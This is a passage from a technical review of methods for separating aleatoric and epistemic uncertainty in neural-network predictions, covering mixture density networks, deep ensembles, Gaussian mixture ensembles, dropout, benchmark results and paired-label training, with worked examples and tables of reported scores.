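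The most relevant test involved five linked particles, each with two resting positions, at −1 and 1. Random kicks can push a particle from one to the other. The network receives the starting positions, the strength of the kicks and the strength of the links, and predicts the positions at four later moments. The researchers trained an ensemble of eight MDNs on 1,000 examples chosen from a large pool. The final test NLL was 71 when they chose examples by the entropy bound, 122 by the variance of the means, and 518 at random.

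This supports the argument that variance misses useful disagreements, but all three scores come from networks that still predicted badly. The particles rarely move far beyond their resting positions, so a fixed Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 for each of the 20 values would probably score about 42 or better. In another test, with a one-dimensional target, the two measures were much closer, at 1.99 and 2.06.

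### Monte Carlo dropout

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, and Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At every training step, the program sets each hidden unit to zero with some probability p, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Users normally switch dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different predictions. They then treat the runs as members of an ensemble (50 runs of an MDN give 50 mixtures) and apply the same formulas.

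This saves training time but not prediction time, since every prediction needs many runs. According to El-Laham and colleagues, the original version also used one constant noise variance for all inputs, which the user had to choose using held-out data.

A small calculation shows what the spread between runs depends on. Suppose dropout applies only to the last hidden layer, and unit j contributes c_j to the predicted mean. Programs usually scale up the units that stay on by 1/(1 − p), to keep the average the same. The variance of the mean between runs is then

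p/(1 − p) · Σ_j c_j²

Two networks can both predict a mean of 1 with p = 0.1 and still have different variances. If ten units contribute 0.1 each, the variance is 0.011. If 100 units contribute 0.01 each, it is 0.0011. Raising p to 0.2 more than doubles both variances. The amount of training data affects the variance only through the contributions. So the variance can be a useful sign of ignorance, but its size depends heavily on p and on how the prediction is divided among the units.

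### Deep Gaussian mixture ensembles

El-Laham and colleagues wanted an ensemble that could also predict several separate outcomes. Each member of a standard deep ensemble predicts a single Gaussian. When the targets form two clusters, every member covers both with one wide Gaussian, and averaging these Gaussians doesn't recover the two clusters.

The deep Gaussian mixture ensemble (DGME) has K networks that each predict one mean and one variance. The combined density is a Gaussian mixture, as in an MDN, but each component comes from a separate network and the mixing weights are the same for every input. A DGME therefore cannot make the probability of an outcome change with x by changing only the mixing weights, as an MDN can.

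Training begins with random networks and equal weights and uses expectation maximization. Each round has two steps:

1. **Expectation.** The program computes the responsibility γ_k of each network for each training example, using the current means, variances and weights.
2. **Maximization.** Each weight π_k becomes the average of γ_k over all the examples. Each network then trains on its own NLL, with every example weighted by γ_k. It minimizes the sum of γ_k [log σ_k² + (y − μ_k)²/σ_k²] over the examples.

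If all the responsibilities are equal, one round is the same as training a deep ensemble. In later rounds, a network that fits some examples better than the other networks do has a higher responsibility for them. Those examples then get more weight in its training, so the networks gradually specialise.

El-Laham and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, this training can reach at least as high a likelihood on the training data as a deep ensemble, because every member of a deep ensemble must give each target a high density, whereas only one member of a mixture must. This freedom helps in predicting a density but causes the trouble in separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

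### Two clusters, and two opposite splits

Their toy test makes the difference clear. The targets follow

y = u x³ + ε

where u is 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and the noise ε has variance 9. There were 800 training examples, with x between −4 and 4. An MDN and a DGME, both with two components, found the two branches, and the DGME also recovered the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 accurately. The members of the deep ensemble predicted one wide Gaussian each.

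The number of rounds affects how well the DGME fits the training data, even when the total is fixed at 50 passes. Its training NLL was 3.02 after ten rounds of five passes, but 3.53 after one round of 50. In a version with only one branch, the NLL was about 2.6 either way, since there was nothing to divide.

Now consider x = 3, where the branches are at 27 and −27. The true mean is 10.8 and the true variance is 621, of which 612 comes from the choice of branch. With unlimited data and perfect training, the ensemble formula, weighted by π for the DGME, would give the following:

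| Model | Average of the members' variances | Variance of the members' means |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of single Gaussians | 621 | 0 |
| DGME with two members | 9 | 612 |
| Deep ensemble of two-component MDNs | 621 | 0 |

Nothing remains to be learned, so all the variance is aleatoric by the usual definition. Only the ensemble of MDNs gets both the density and the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance right. The deep ensemble of single Gaussians splits the variance correctly, but its density has the wrong shape. The DGME gets the density right, but 99 percent of its variance would count as epistemic under the same formula.

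El-Laham and colleagues do not make this mistake. Because their training produces only one set of parameters, they rely on Monte Carlo dropout for epistemic uncertainty. To sample a prediction, the program picks a network according to the weights, switches off a random part of it and draws from its Gaussian. (The printed formula keeps each parameter with the dropout probability, when it should drop it with that probability.)

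Their experiments show that the dropout matters in practice. On the one-branch version with Gaussian noise, they tested a DGME on inputs that extended beyond the training range. These were the average NLLs:

| Dropout probability | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 7.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.59 | 4.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.63 | 4.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.70 | 4.10 |

The best possible NLL is 2.52, so the model without dropout fit the training data almost perfectly and was far too confident on the test data. Using several networks did not prevent this. Dropout lowered the test NLL a lot, but it was still well above the optimum.

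### Results on real data

The paper compares the methods on seven standard regression data sets, without dropout for the MDNs and DGMEs. These results therefore concern how well the densities fit, and say nothing about epistemic uncertainty. All the DGMEs had five networks, and the results below are for ten rounds. The comparison with the deep ensemble reduces each prediction to one Gaussian with the same mean and variance, whereas the comparison with the MDN uses the full mixtures. The values are test NLLs:

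| Data set | One Gaussian: deep ensemble | One Gaussian: DGME | Full mixture: MDN | Full mixture: DGME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.41 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Concrete strength | 3.06 | 2.94 | 3.04 | 2.94 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Robot arm | −1.20 | −1.25 | −1.17 | −1.24 |
| Power plant | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.75 |
| Wine quality | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
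| Yacht resistance | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The DGME beat the deep ensemble on four data sets, tied on one and lost on two. It beat the plain MDN on four and lost on three, though many of the differences are smaller than the variation between test splits. Its single-Gaussian score on wine is the worst of all the methods, so its low mixture score there may come from narrow components centered on the whole-number quality ratings. The paper lists full-mixture scores for the deep ensemble, but they are identical to its single-Gaussian scores on every data set, so they don't allow a fair comparison.

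Prediction errors were similarly mixed. Of these three methods, the DGME had the lowest root-mean-square error on concrete, the robot arm, the power plant and yachts, while the MDN had the lowest on housing and energy. More rounds also take more time, and the paper does not make clear whether the ten-round DGME was trained for more passes through the data than the other methods.

In the last comparison, recurrent networks predicted the next day's closing price of a stock from the previous 30 trading days. It included MultiSWAG, which trains several networks and also samples variations of each one's parameters. The test period for Google was fairly calm, the one for Royal Caribbean followed the market shock of early 2020, and the one for GameStop followed the stock's bubble:

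| Method | Google: error | Google: NLL | Royal Caribbean: error | Royal Caribbean: NLL | GameStop: error | GameStop: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | 2.74 | 2.46 | 15.01 | 18.83 | 11.14 | 6.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.86 | 2.98 | 16.19 | 6.12 | 2.70 | 2.46 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.73 | 2.44 | 14.92 | 5.94 | 3.21 | 2.66 |
| MultiSWAG | 2.71 | 2.54 | 11.73 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| DGME | 2.71 | 2.43 | 14.49 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 2.61 |

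On Google, all the methods except dropout performed almost equally. On Royal Caribbean, the DGME had the best NLL and MultiSWAG the smallest error. On GameStop, MultiSWAG did best on both measures, and dropout also beat the DGME. El-Laham and colleagues suggest that MultiSWAG handles epistemic uncertainty better, which would matter most when the market changes. This explanation is plausible and fits the MDN's very poor scores on the two troubled stocks. But three stocks are weak evidence, and the study did not compare the methods with the simplest forecast, that tomorrow's price will equal today's.

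### Rival explanations and parts of one explanation

The members of a deep ensemble and of a DGME can have the same architecture, but training gives them different roles. Each member of a deep ensemble has to account for every training example, so the members are alternative explanations of the same data. In a trained DGME, each member accounts for its share of the examples, and the members together form one explanation.

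*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) illustrates this distinction with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, so a majority vote among the circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging instead assumes that exactly one circle produced all the labels. As the data accumulate, it puts more and more weight on the circle that fits best, and its accuracy falls, because classifying every point correctly requires all three.

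In a deep ensemble, the weights stay equal and the members change. With more data, the members should all move toward the true density and stop disagreeing. The members of a DGME, like the components of an MDN, do not converge in this way, since the branches at 27 and −27 are still there after a million examples. After only a few rounds, a DGME is somewhere between a deep ensemble and an MDN. Its members disagree partly from ignorance and partly from specialisation, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the members' outputs.

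Training members jointly can also create disagreement that has nothing to do with the data. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this for ensembles that average their members' predictions. It compares training each member on its own loss with training all of them on the loss of their average. If the right answer is 1, two jointly trained members can output 1 + b and 1 − b for any b without changing their average, and the variance of their predictions is then b². On a large image-classification task, five jointly trained networks of one type were right 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for five trained separately.

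The components of an MDN have less freedom than that, because moving two means apart changes the density. But they also train jointly, and very different splits can have nearly the same negative log-likelihood.

Separate training is necessary, but not sufficient, for interpreting disagreement between ensemble members as a lack of knowledge. Guilhoto and colleagues prove that the mutual information goes to zero as data increase, provided that the model can represent the true density and that training finds it. Every member then ends up with the true density, so they agree. But members can also agree because they share a mistake. If they are all too simple to represent the pattern, or all treat two different inputs as the same, their agreement isn't evidence that they have learned the true density.

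The machine-parts factory is an extreme case. In both worlds, well-trained MDNs would all predict −1 or 1 with equal probability for a new part. The variance of their means would be close to zero, which is correct in world A, where each reading is random, but wrong in world B, where each part has a fixed value. Adding members would not help, since the training data would look the same in both worlds.

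## How well does the separation work when it is tested?

In tests, deep ensembles only partly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their aleatoric estimates usually rise with the noise, but they often change even when researchers alter only the amount of training data. Their epistemic estimates are more useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty than for measuring how large that uncertainty is.

### What a test needs

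With most real data, nobody knows how much of the spread is noise. One solution is to generate the targets and add noise of a known size. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler, 2026) provides 13 partly synthetic data sets for which users can compute the true uncertainty. Repeated measurements of the same input would also reveal the noise, and Foglia and colleagues train a single network on pairs of such measurements.

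Another approach is to change one thing and see which estimate moves. More training data should lower the epistemic estimate but not change the aleatoric one, while unfamiliar inputs should raise the epistemic estimate. Adding noise should raise the aleatoric estimate, but how it should affect the epistemic estimate is less obvious. *JUCAL* points out that less noise indirectly lowers epistemic uncertainty too.

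*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate for each 1% rise in the aleatoric estimate. It counts a ratio of 0 as perfect separation, 1 as none, and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. But when a constant is estimated from n noisy targets, the correct epistemic variance is proportional to the noise variance, so a perfect method would have a ratio of 1. With mutual information, the correct epistemic value is ½ log(1 + 1/n), which doesn't depend on the noise. The test is therefore fair to entropy measures in this case but not to variances. The paper applies the ratio to classifiers, using mutual information and a measure of its own.

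### An ensemble of MDNs for MRI scans

The scans in the MRI study by Casali and colleagues track the movement of water in tissue. The signal fades as the scanner's diffusion setting b increases:

S(b)/S(0) = f exp(−bD*) + (1 − f) exp(−bD)

D describes ordinary diffusion, D* the faster movement of blood in the smallest vessels, and f the share of the signal from this blood. The networks estimated all three from the signal at 14 settings.

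The team trained each of the five MDNs, which had two hidden layers of 64 units, on 200,000 simulated signals. They chose ten mixture components after trying between two and 20. They tested the networks on 600 simulated images, with 200 at each of three signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs), and on scans of 54 mouse brains. Some of the mice had a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease.

On the simulated images, the researchers checked how often the true value fell inside the predicted intervals. The miscalibration in this table is the average gap between the stated and the actual frequency, and the widths are percentages of each property's range:

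| Property | Miscalibration: MDNs | Miscalibration: single Gaussians | Width of 90% interval: MDNs | Width of 90% interval: single Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.41% | 7.86% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| f | 0.71% | 3.20% | 17.2% | 21.1% |
| D* | 3.38% | 0.61% | about 52% | about 52% |

The MDNs were better calibrated and more precise for D and f, but slightly overconfident for D*. These figures concern only the total uncertainty, not its division. The next table gives the MDN ensemble's two estimates as median standard deviations, again in percent of the range:

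| Scans | Aleatoric: D | Aleatoric: f | Aleatoric: D* | Epistemic: D | Epistemic: f | Epistemic: D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, SNR 25 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 21.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Simulated, SNR 50 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 14.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Simulated, SNR 100 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Mouse brains | 2.2 | 6.5 | 30.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The aleatoric estimates fell as the signal became cleaner, as they should. The epistemic estimates also fell, by 40 to 60 percent between the lowest and highest SNR, although the networks and their training data were the same. This second fall may be correct, because a noisy signal is compatible with a wider range of answers, which makes their average harder to learn. A stricter test would have compared the aleatoric estimates with their true values, which the signal formula and the known noise determine.

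For the real scans, the MDNs' epistemic estimates exceeded the simulated range only for D*, and only barely, so they are weak evidence for the mismatch with the simulations that Casali and colleagues suspected. The clear change was in the aleatoric estimate for D*, which was 30.6 percent. If D* were equally likely to be anywhere in its range, its standard deviation would be 28.9 percent, so the MDNs extracted almost no information about it.

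That may be the right answer. The MDNs estimated f at about 1.4 percent in the mouse brains, whereas the simulated values were spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent. When the vessels contribute so little to the signal, it carries little information about how the blood in them moves, even if the simulations are accurate. The real scans therefore don't show whether the epistemic estimate can detect a mismatch. Casali and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, using simulated signals from outside the training range.

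### Early signs that the estimates interact

In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) compared an ensemble of five networks with three methods that randomize one network: dropout, DropConnect (which switches off individual weights) and Flipout (which draws the weights from learned Gaussians). In one task, the networks learned a wavy curve with known noise, and in another they classified the emotion in photographs of faces.

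Valdenegro-Toro and Mori expected every method to give the same aleatoric estimate, since the noise belongs to the data, but the estimates differed. Dropout and DropConnect also overestimated epistemic uncertainty on the training range of the curve. Flipout's epistemic estimate was almost zero in both tasks, even for faces that it misclassified. Changing the loss to β-NLL raised the ensemble's epistemic estimate outside the training range. They judged ensembles the best overall, but they based this mostly on plots, without a score for separation.

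*DeepUQ* (2024) compared aleatoric estimates with known noise at three levels in four regression experiments. The ensembles' estimates rose with the noise, but they were often too large or too small, especially when the noise was high. A test that checks only whether estimates rise with the noise can therefore miss errors in their size.

### Benchmarks on images

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), the first large benchmark of separation, covered 19 methods. Twelve of them produce several predictions per image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into two estimates. The rank correlation between these estimates is 1 if both put the images in the same order. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 on CIFAR-10, a set of small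 photographs in ten categories.

Some correlation between the two uncertainty estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. But they based the calculation on the models' own epistemic estimates, so that limit depends on the kind of estimate being tested.

They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they estimated aleatoric uncertainty from an ordinary network's output and epistemic uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. This shows that the two estimates don't have to be strongly correlated on these data. However, the Mahalanobis method had been tuned on the same type and strength of image corruption as in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next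 strength.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a correlation alone doesn't prove failure. If noisy inputs really are also the unfamiliar ones, two correct estimates must correlate. They therefore changed one cause at a time. In one experiment they trained classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of the data, and in the other they scrambled between 0 and 100 percent of the training labels.

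They used the loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the true uncertainty. The epistemic estimate should follow it closely in the first experiment and not at all in the second, and the aleatoric estimate should do the reverse. Their error score averages the four deviations from these ideals. A method that reported the total uncertainty under both names would score about 0.5, because it would follow accuracy in both experiments. These are the averages over four data sets:

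| Method | Variance formula | Entropy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.590 | 0.434 |

With the variance formula, no method beat the useless strategy of reporting the total uncertainty as both kinds. One reason is that, for classifiers, the formula averages the members' raw scores for each class, adds random variation to match their disagreement, and reports the entropy of the resulting probabilities as epistemic uncertainty. If the members all rate two classes as equally likely, that entropy is at its maximum even though they don't disagree.

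The entropy formula did better, but only slightly for most methods. De Jong and colleagues call ensembles the best choice, but Flipout averaged lower in their results. Flipout's near-zero epistemic estimates in 2022 came from a version with its prior switched off, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setup.

The most common fault was that the aleatoric estimate changed with the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, it rose as the training set grew. This fits Alamri and colleagues' finding that networks trained on few examples memorize them and predict too little spread.

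An ensemble trained on ImageNet did better, with a score of 0.248. Its epistemic estimate passed both tests, and the estimate's correlation with accuracy was only 0.015 as the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate followed the label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation with accuracy was also 0.947 as the amount of data changed. A correlation doesn't show how much the estimate changed, so a small but steady drift would score as badly as a large one. De Jong and colleagues add that success across a data set doesn't guarantee a correct split for each image.

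*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on the task of dividing images into regions, using three data sets. Deep ensembles consistently did best. The study suggests that the two estimates may become entangled when the epistemic estimate shrinks toward zero.

### A Bayesian network against an MDN

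Ghosh and Barnett compared a Bayesian neural network with an MDN on four synthetic problems. Each had 800 examples, with x between −3 and 3 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Three problems had a single curve, and in the bimodal one y was near x + 1 or −x − 1 with equal probability. Both networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the MDN had five components. The first two columns give their test NLLs. The others, calculated from the formulas, give the best possible NLL and that of one fixed Gaussian that ignores x:

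| Problem | Bayesian network | MDN | Best possible | Fixed Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve | 1.08 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 3.7 |
| Curve in two pieces | 3.56 | 1.26 | −0.88 | 2.6 |
| Bimodal | 37.35 | 0.59 | about −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Sum of two waves | 20.47 | −0.15 | −0.88 | 1.1 |

The MDN did better every time but was still well short of the optimum. Ghosh and Barnett say that the Bayesian network's predictions were too spread out and that it could not represent two branches. Neither problem explains the network's NLLs of 37 and 20, since a single wide Gaussian would have scored about 2 and 1. The network's predictions must have been far too narrow in many places. The comparison shows that this Bayesian network worked badly, but not that Bayesian networks in general are worse.

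They also trained both models to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. Both used a convolutional network, and the MDN had three components. They plotted the predictions with error bars but gave no scores. The Bayesian network's error bars were longer where training data were scarce, while the MDN's were longer overall and more even across ages.

The two models' error bars measure different things. The Bayesian network's error bars show how much its prediction varies across draws of the weights, and they leave out the noise. The MDN's error bars show the standard deviation of the whole mixture from one set of weights. With unlimited data, the Bayesian network's error bars should shrink to zero, while the MDN's should approach the true spread of bone age for similar X-rays. Longer bars for the MDN therefore don't mean it is less certain about the same thing. The experiment compares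 an epistemic estimate from one model with an aleatoric estimate from another, so it can't test whether either model separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Why ensembles fail to separate the two

One cause is that all members can miss the same pattern. *Position* demonstrates this with the curve

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

where x is between 0 and 1 and the noise ε has variance x⁴. Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with very little noise. For larger x, it is smooth but noisy. An ensemble of single-Gaussian networks failed to learn the waves. Its aleatoric estimate there was much too high, and its epistemic estimate was low.

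This happens because a network fits its variance to its own squared errors. If the true curve is f(x), the variance it learns is roughly

σ²(x) = noise variance + (f(x) − μ(x))²

At x = 0.1, the true noise variance is 0.0001. A network that predicts zero throughout the waves would learn a variance of about 0.5. If every ensemble member does this, their means agree, so the ensemble formula counts the whole error as noise. An MDN might instead place components near the crests and troughs, but the formula would still count the distance between those components as aleatoric uncertainty.

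Ensemble members also agree too closely because they train on the same examples. *Position* estimated how much predictions would vary with new data by drawing 20 data sets and training ten networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of ten captured only the variation from random starting weights and the order of training, so its epistemic estimate was too low. Training each member on a resampled version of the data did not fully correct this.

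*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends ensembles on this point. On CIFAR-10, ensembles measured the uncertainty from random training choices well, and the uncertainty from resampling the data rose by only 0.11 for every unit of it. The part that ensembles miss may therefore be small for large image classifiers. But the proportion depends on the problem, and in the example of fitting a constant, all the uncertainty comes from the data.

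The paper suggests that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Averaging more networks makes the prediction more stable, but the usual epistemic estimate doesn't reflect this. It measures how much individual networks differ, which stays about the same as more are added.

Even that estimate is unreliable when the ensemble is small. If the members' means follow a Gaussian, the variance calculated from five members will be between 0.12 and 2.8 times its true value 95 percent of the time. With 20 members, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. A small ensemble can therefore easily give very different epistemic estimates for two equally unfamiliar inputs.

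Adding ensemble members helps only if they differ enough. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that, in a model with several output heads, five heads with different settings gave a better epistemic signal than 15 with identical settings. De Jong and colleagues saw a similar problem in an ensemble of three networks that started from the same pretrained weights. Its epistemic estimates were very small, and its error score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch.

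Far from the training data, the noise estimate can also be wrong. In Valdenegro-Toro and Mori's curve, the noise grew with x. The training data stopped at x = 10, and the true standard deviation was 1.5 times as large at x = 15 as at x = 10, but the ensemble's aleatoric estimate stayed flat beyond 10. A model cannot learn how noise behaves where it has no data, so this is another form of ignorance. The variance formula leaves it out because the formula's epistemic part counts only disagreement about the mean. Arnez and colleagues likewise warned that learned noise estimates can fail on inputs noisier than any in the training data.

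### Is the right order enough?

Defenders of ensembles can accept that the estimated amounts of uncertainty are wrong, because someone choosing which examples to label, or when to raise an alarm, may only need to know which inputs are more uncertain than others. Rescaling can also partly correct the amounts afterward. The rescaling that Busk and colleagues apply to their molecular predictions, for example, does this without reversing the order of any two molecules ranked by uncertainty.

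Some evidence supports this defense. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that, on tables of numerical data, a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate rose more on shifted inputs than the estimates from dropout and from a type of ensemble that needs less computation. In Guilhoto and colleagues' particle experiment, choosing training examples by the disagreement between MDNs gave much better results than choosing at random.

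But a useful ranking doesn't show that the separation works. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, based on their accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. A method can do well on all three without dividing its uncertainty correctly. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods were about as good as an ordinary single network at ranking images by how likely the prediction was to be wrong.

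Their results on corrupted images are more damaging, because the epistemic estimate is supposed to be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement between a method's predictions was often not the best way to summarize them. Among the methods that make several predictions, the best was an ensemble whose members share everything but their output layers. Its advantage over an ordinary network disappeared when the researchers used its epistemic estimate instead of its best summary.

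The order of the epistemic estimates can also be wrong. On the wavy part of the curve in *Position*, the ensemble made large errors that a better model could have avoided, yet its epistemic estimate was low, so a user who ranked inputs by that estimate would not collect more data there. *Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic errors, for example with held-out data. Held-out data would show that the errors are large, but the inflated noise estimate would match them, so the predictions could still look well calibrated. Training a more flexible network is a better check, because if the held-out error falls, some of the supposed noise was a pattern that the first model had missed.

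## Can a single network separate them with different data or outputs?

A single network can separate the two kinds of uncertainty if its training data contain two independent answers for each input, at least for inputs like those in training. Other methods also start from one trained network, but they either turn it into many networks or rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with ordinary data.

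### Predicting a second answer after the first

Johnson and colleagues train a network on paired responses, so each example consists of an input x and two independent answers, y₁ and y₂. The network first predicts y₁ from x, then predicts y₂ from x and y₁ together. The loss is the sum of the two NLLs:

E = −log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₂|x, y₁)

They compare this to a student who peeks at another student's answer. An expert gains nothing by peeking, so if the first answer improves the second prediction, the network must have lacked some knowledge about the input.

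In the machine-parts factory, the first prediction for a new part gives −1 and +1 equal probability in both worlds. If the first reading is +1, the second prediction stays the same in world A, where each reading is random, but becomes +1 with near certainty in world B, where each part has a fixed value. The covariance between the two predicted readings is 0 in world A and 1 in world B, which is the correct epistemic variance in each.

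After training, the user no longer needs a second answer. The program feeds the network's own first guess back in as if it were an observed answer and measures how much the second prediction changes.

For answers that fall into categories, Johnson and colleagues calculate the epistemic variance of each answer's probability as

p(y|x) · [p(y|x, first answer was y) − p(y|x)]

For a reading of +1, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 in world A and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 in world B. The value in world B is the variance of a probability that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the network is calibrated on pairs, these variances are provably correct on average over the inputs it does not distinguish.

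### Images, digits and thin ice

Their main test used 10,000 small photographs that more than 50 people each had labeled. The networks had to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares the predicted epistemic variance with the actual squared error, both summed over the classes. The calibration error measures the gap between them across groups of images:

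| Method | Predicted | Actual | Calibration error | Harder: predicted | Harder: actual | Harder: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.089 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
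| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

(Evidential networks, Epinet and SNGP are explained below.) The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its predicted variance did not change. The variance predicted by the networks trained on pairs closely followed the increase in error. The other methods also trained on both labels for each image, but as separate examples, so the advantage came from predicting the labels jointly.

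In another test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. Early digits came up often in training and later ones rarely. To judge a statement, the researchers took the probability the model gave it and divided that by the probability the model gave it after receiving the same statement as a first answer. For a calibrated model, this ratio is a lower bound on the chance that the statement is true.

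The model had not learned digit 2,506. The ratio was 0.09 for a statement that the digit is spelled "seven", 0.28 for one that its name has five letters, and 0.53 for one that it is even. These are close to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the shares of the ten digits for which each statement is true. But the ratio was at least 0.25 for statements that the digit is six, so the model either leaned toward six or was miscalibrated. Some ratios were also above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

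The last test is closest to world B. A network learned routes across a frozen lake from experts who always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the network was shown the patch only half the time. The demonstrations came in pairs, and both in a pair had the same unsafe patch. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept routes around it. The members of an ensemble trained on single demonstrations would not have disagreed here, because each would have learned the same mixture of routes.

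### Paired measurements in regression

Foglia and colleagues extend the method to numerical targets. Let f(x) be the true mean of y at x. Two independent readings at the same x have an average product of f(x)². If a calibrated network lumps together a set of inputs [x], the covariance it predicts is therefore the average of f² over the set minus the square of the average of f:

cov(x) = variance over [x] of the true means

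This is the epistemic part of the calibrated variance from the theorem described earlier. Subtracting it from the total variance leaves the noise. To compute the covariance, the program draws M samples y_m from the first prediction, whose mean is μ(x), and feeds each one back in to get a second prediction with mean μ(x, y_m):

cov(x) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m y_m μ(x, y_m) − μ(x)²

The synthetic test used targets of x sin(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.5 exp(−x²/2). A network with two hidden layers of 64 units was trained on 1,000 paired examples with x between −6 and 6. Its total variance peaked at x = 0, where the noise was largest, while its covariance was large only outside the training range. The covariance did not change when the noise was scaled to between two-thirds and twice its original level.

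The researchers then trained the same network with one label used twice instead of two independent labels. As their theorem predicts, the covariance recovered only the total uncertainty, and it peaked at 0, as the noise does. The change in architecture therefore does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty without a second independent label.

They also measured lift and drag on a wing section in a wind tunnel. For each angle and air speed, they recorded 1,000 readings a second for ten seconds, then drew 250 readings at random as first answers and another 250 as second answers. They trained at four speeds between 7.3 and 14.1 meters per second and tested at 4.7. The average covariance was about 12 times as high at the new speed, and the share of variation that the network explained fell from 99 to 83 percent. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because the covariance at the new speed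 varied between runs by almost as much as its average value.

A third data set covered the noise of drone propellers with two to five blades. The covariance was 49 percent higher on the test data than on the training data when the team held out the three-bladed propeller, and 139 percent higher when they held out the two-bladed one. The increase should be larger for two blades, because two is outside the range of blade counts in the training data, while three is within it.

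### A mixture density network trained on pairs

Foglia and colleagues use networks that output a single Gaussian, but they note that the theory requires only a distribution whose mean and variance can be computed. An MDN outputs such a distribution. What follows is an inference from their theorem, since neither paper tests an MDN.

One option is to run the same MDN twice, with y₁ as an extra input the second time. Another is to treat the pair (y₁, y₂) as a two-dimensional target. With diagonal covariance matrices, the ideal mixtures for the factory are:

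| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Component means | (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |
| Mixing weights | 1/4 each | 1/2 each |
| Variance of each reading between components | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance between the two readings | 0 | 1 |

Choi and colleagues' 2017 proposal would still fail, because the between-component variance is still the same in both worlds. The new information is whether the components place the two readings on the same side. The mixture has to be larger, because a distribution with J separate peaks for one reading can have up to J² peaks for a pair.

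An MDN could also detect ignorance that doesn't show up in the covariance. Suppose half the parts always read 0 and the other half read −1 or 1 at random. Every part has a true mean of 0, so the covariance between two readings of the same part is 0, even though the network can't tell the two types apart. The joint density still shows that the readings are dependent, because if the first is near 0, the second almost certainly is too. The mutual information between the two readings would measure this dependence.

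### What the pairs must provide

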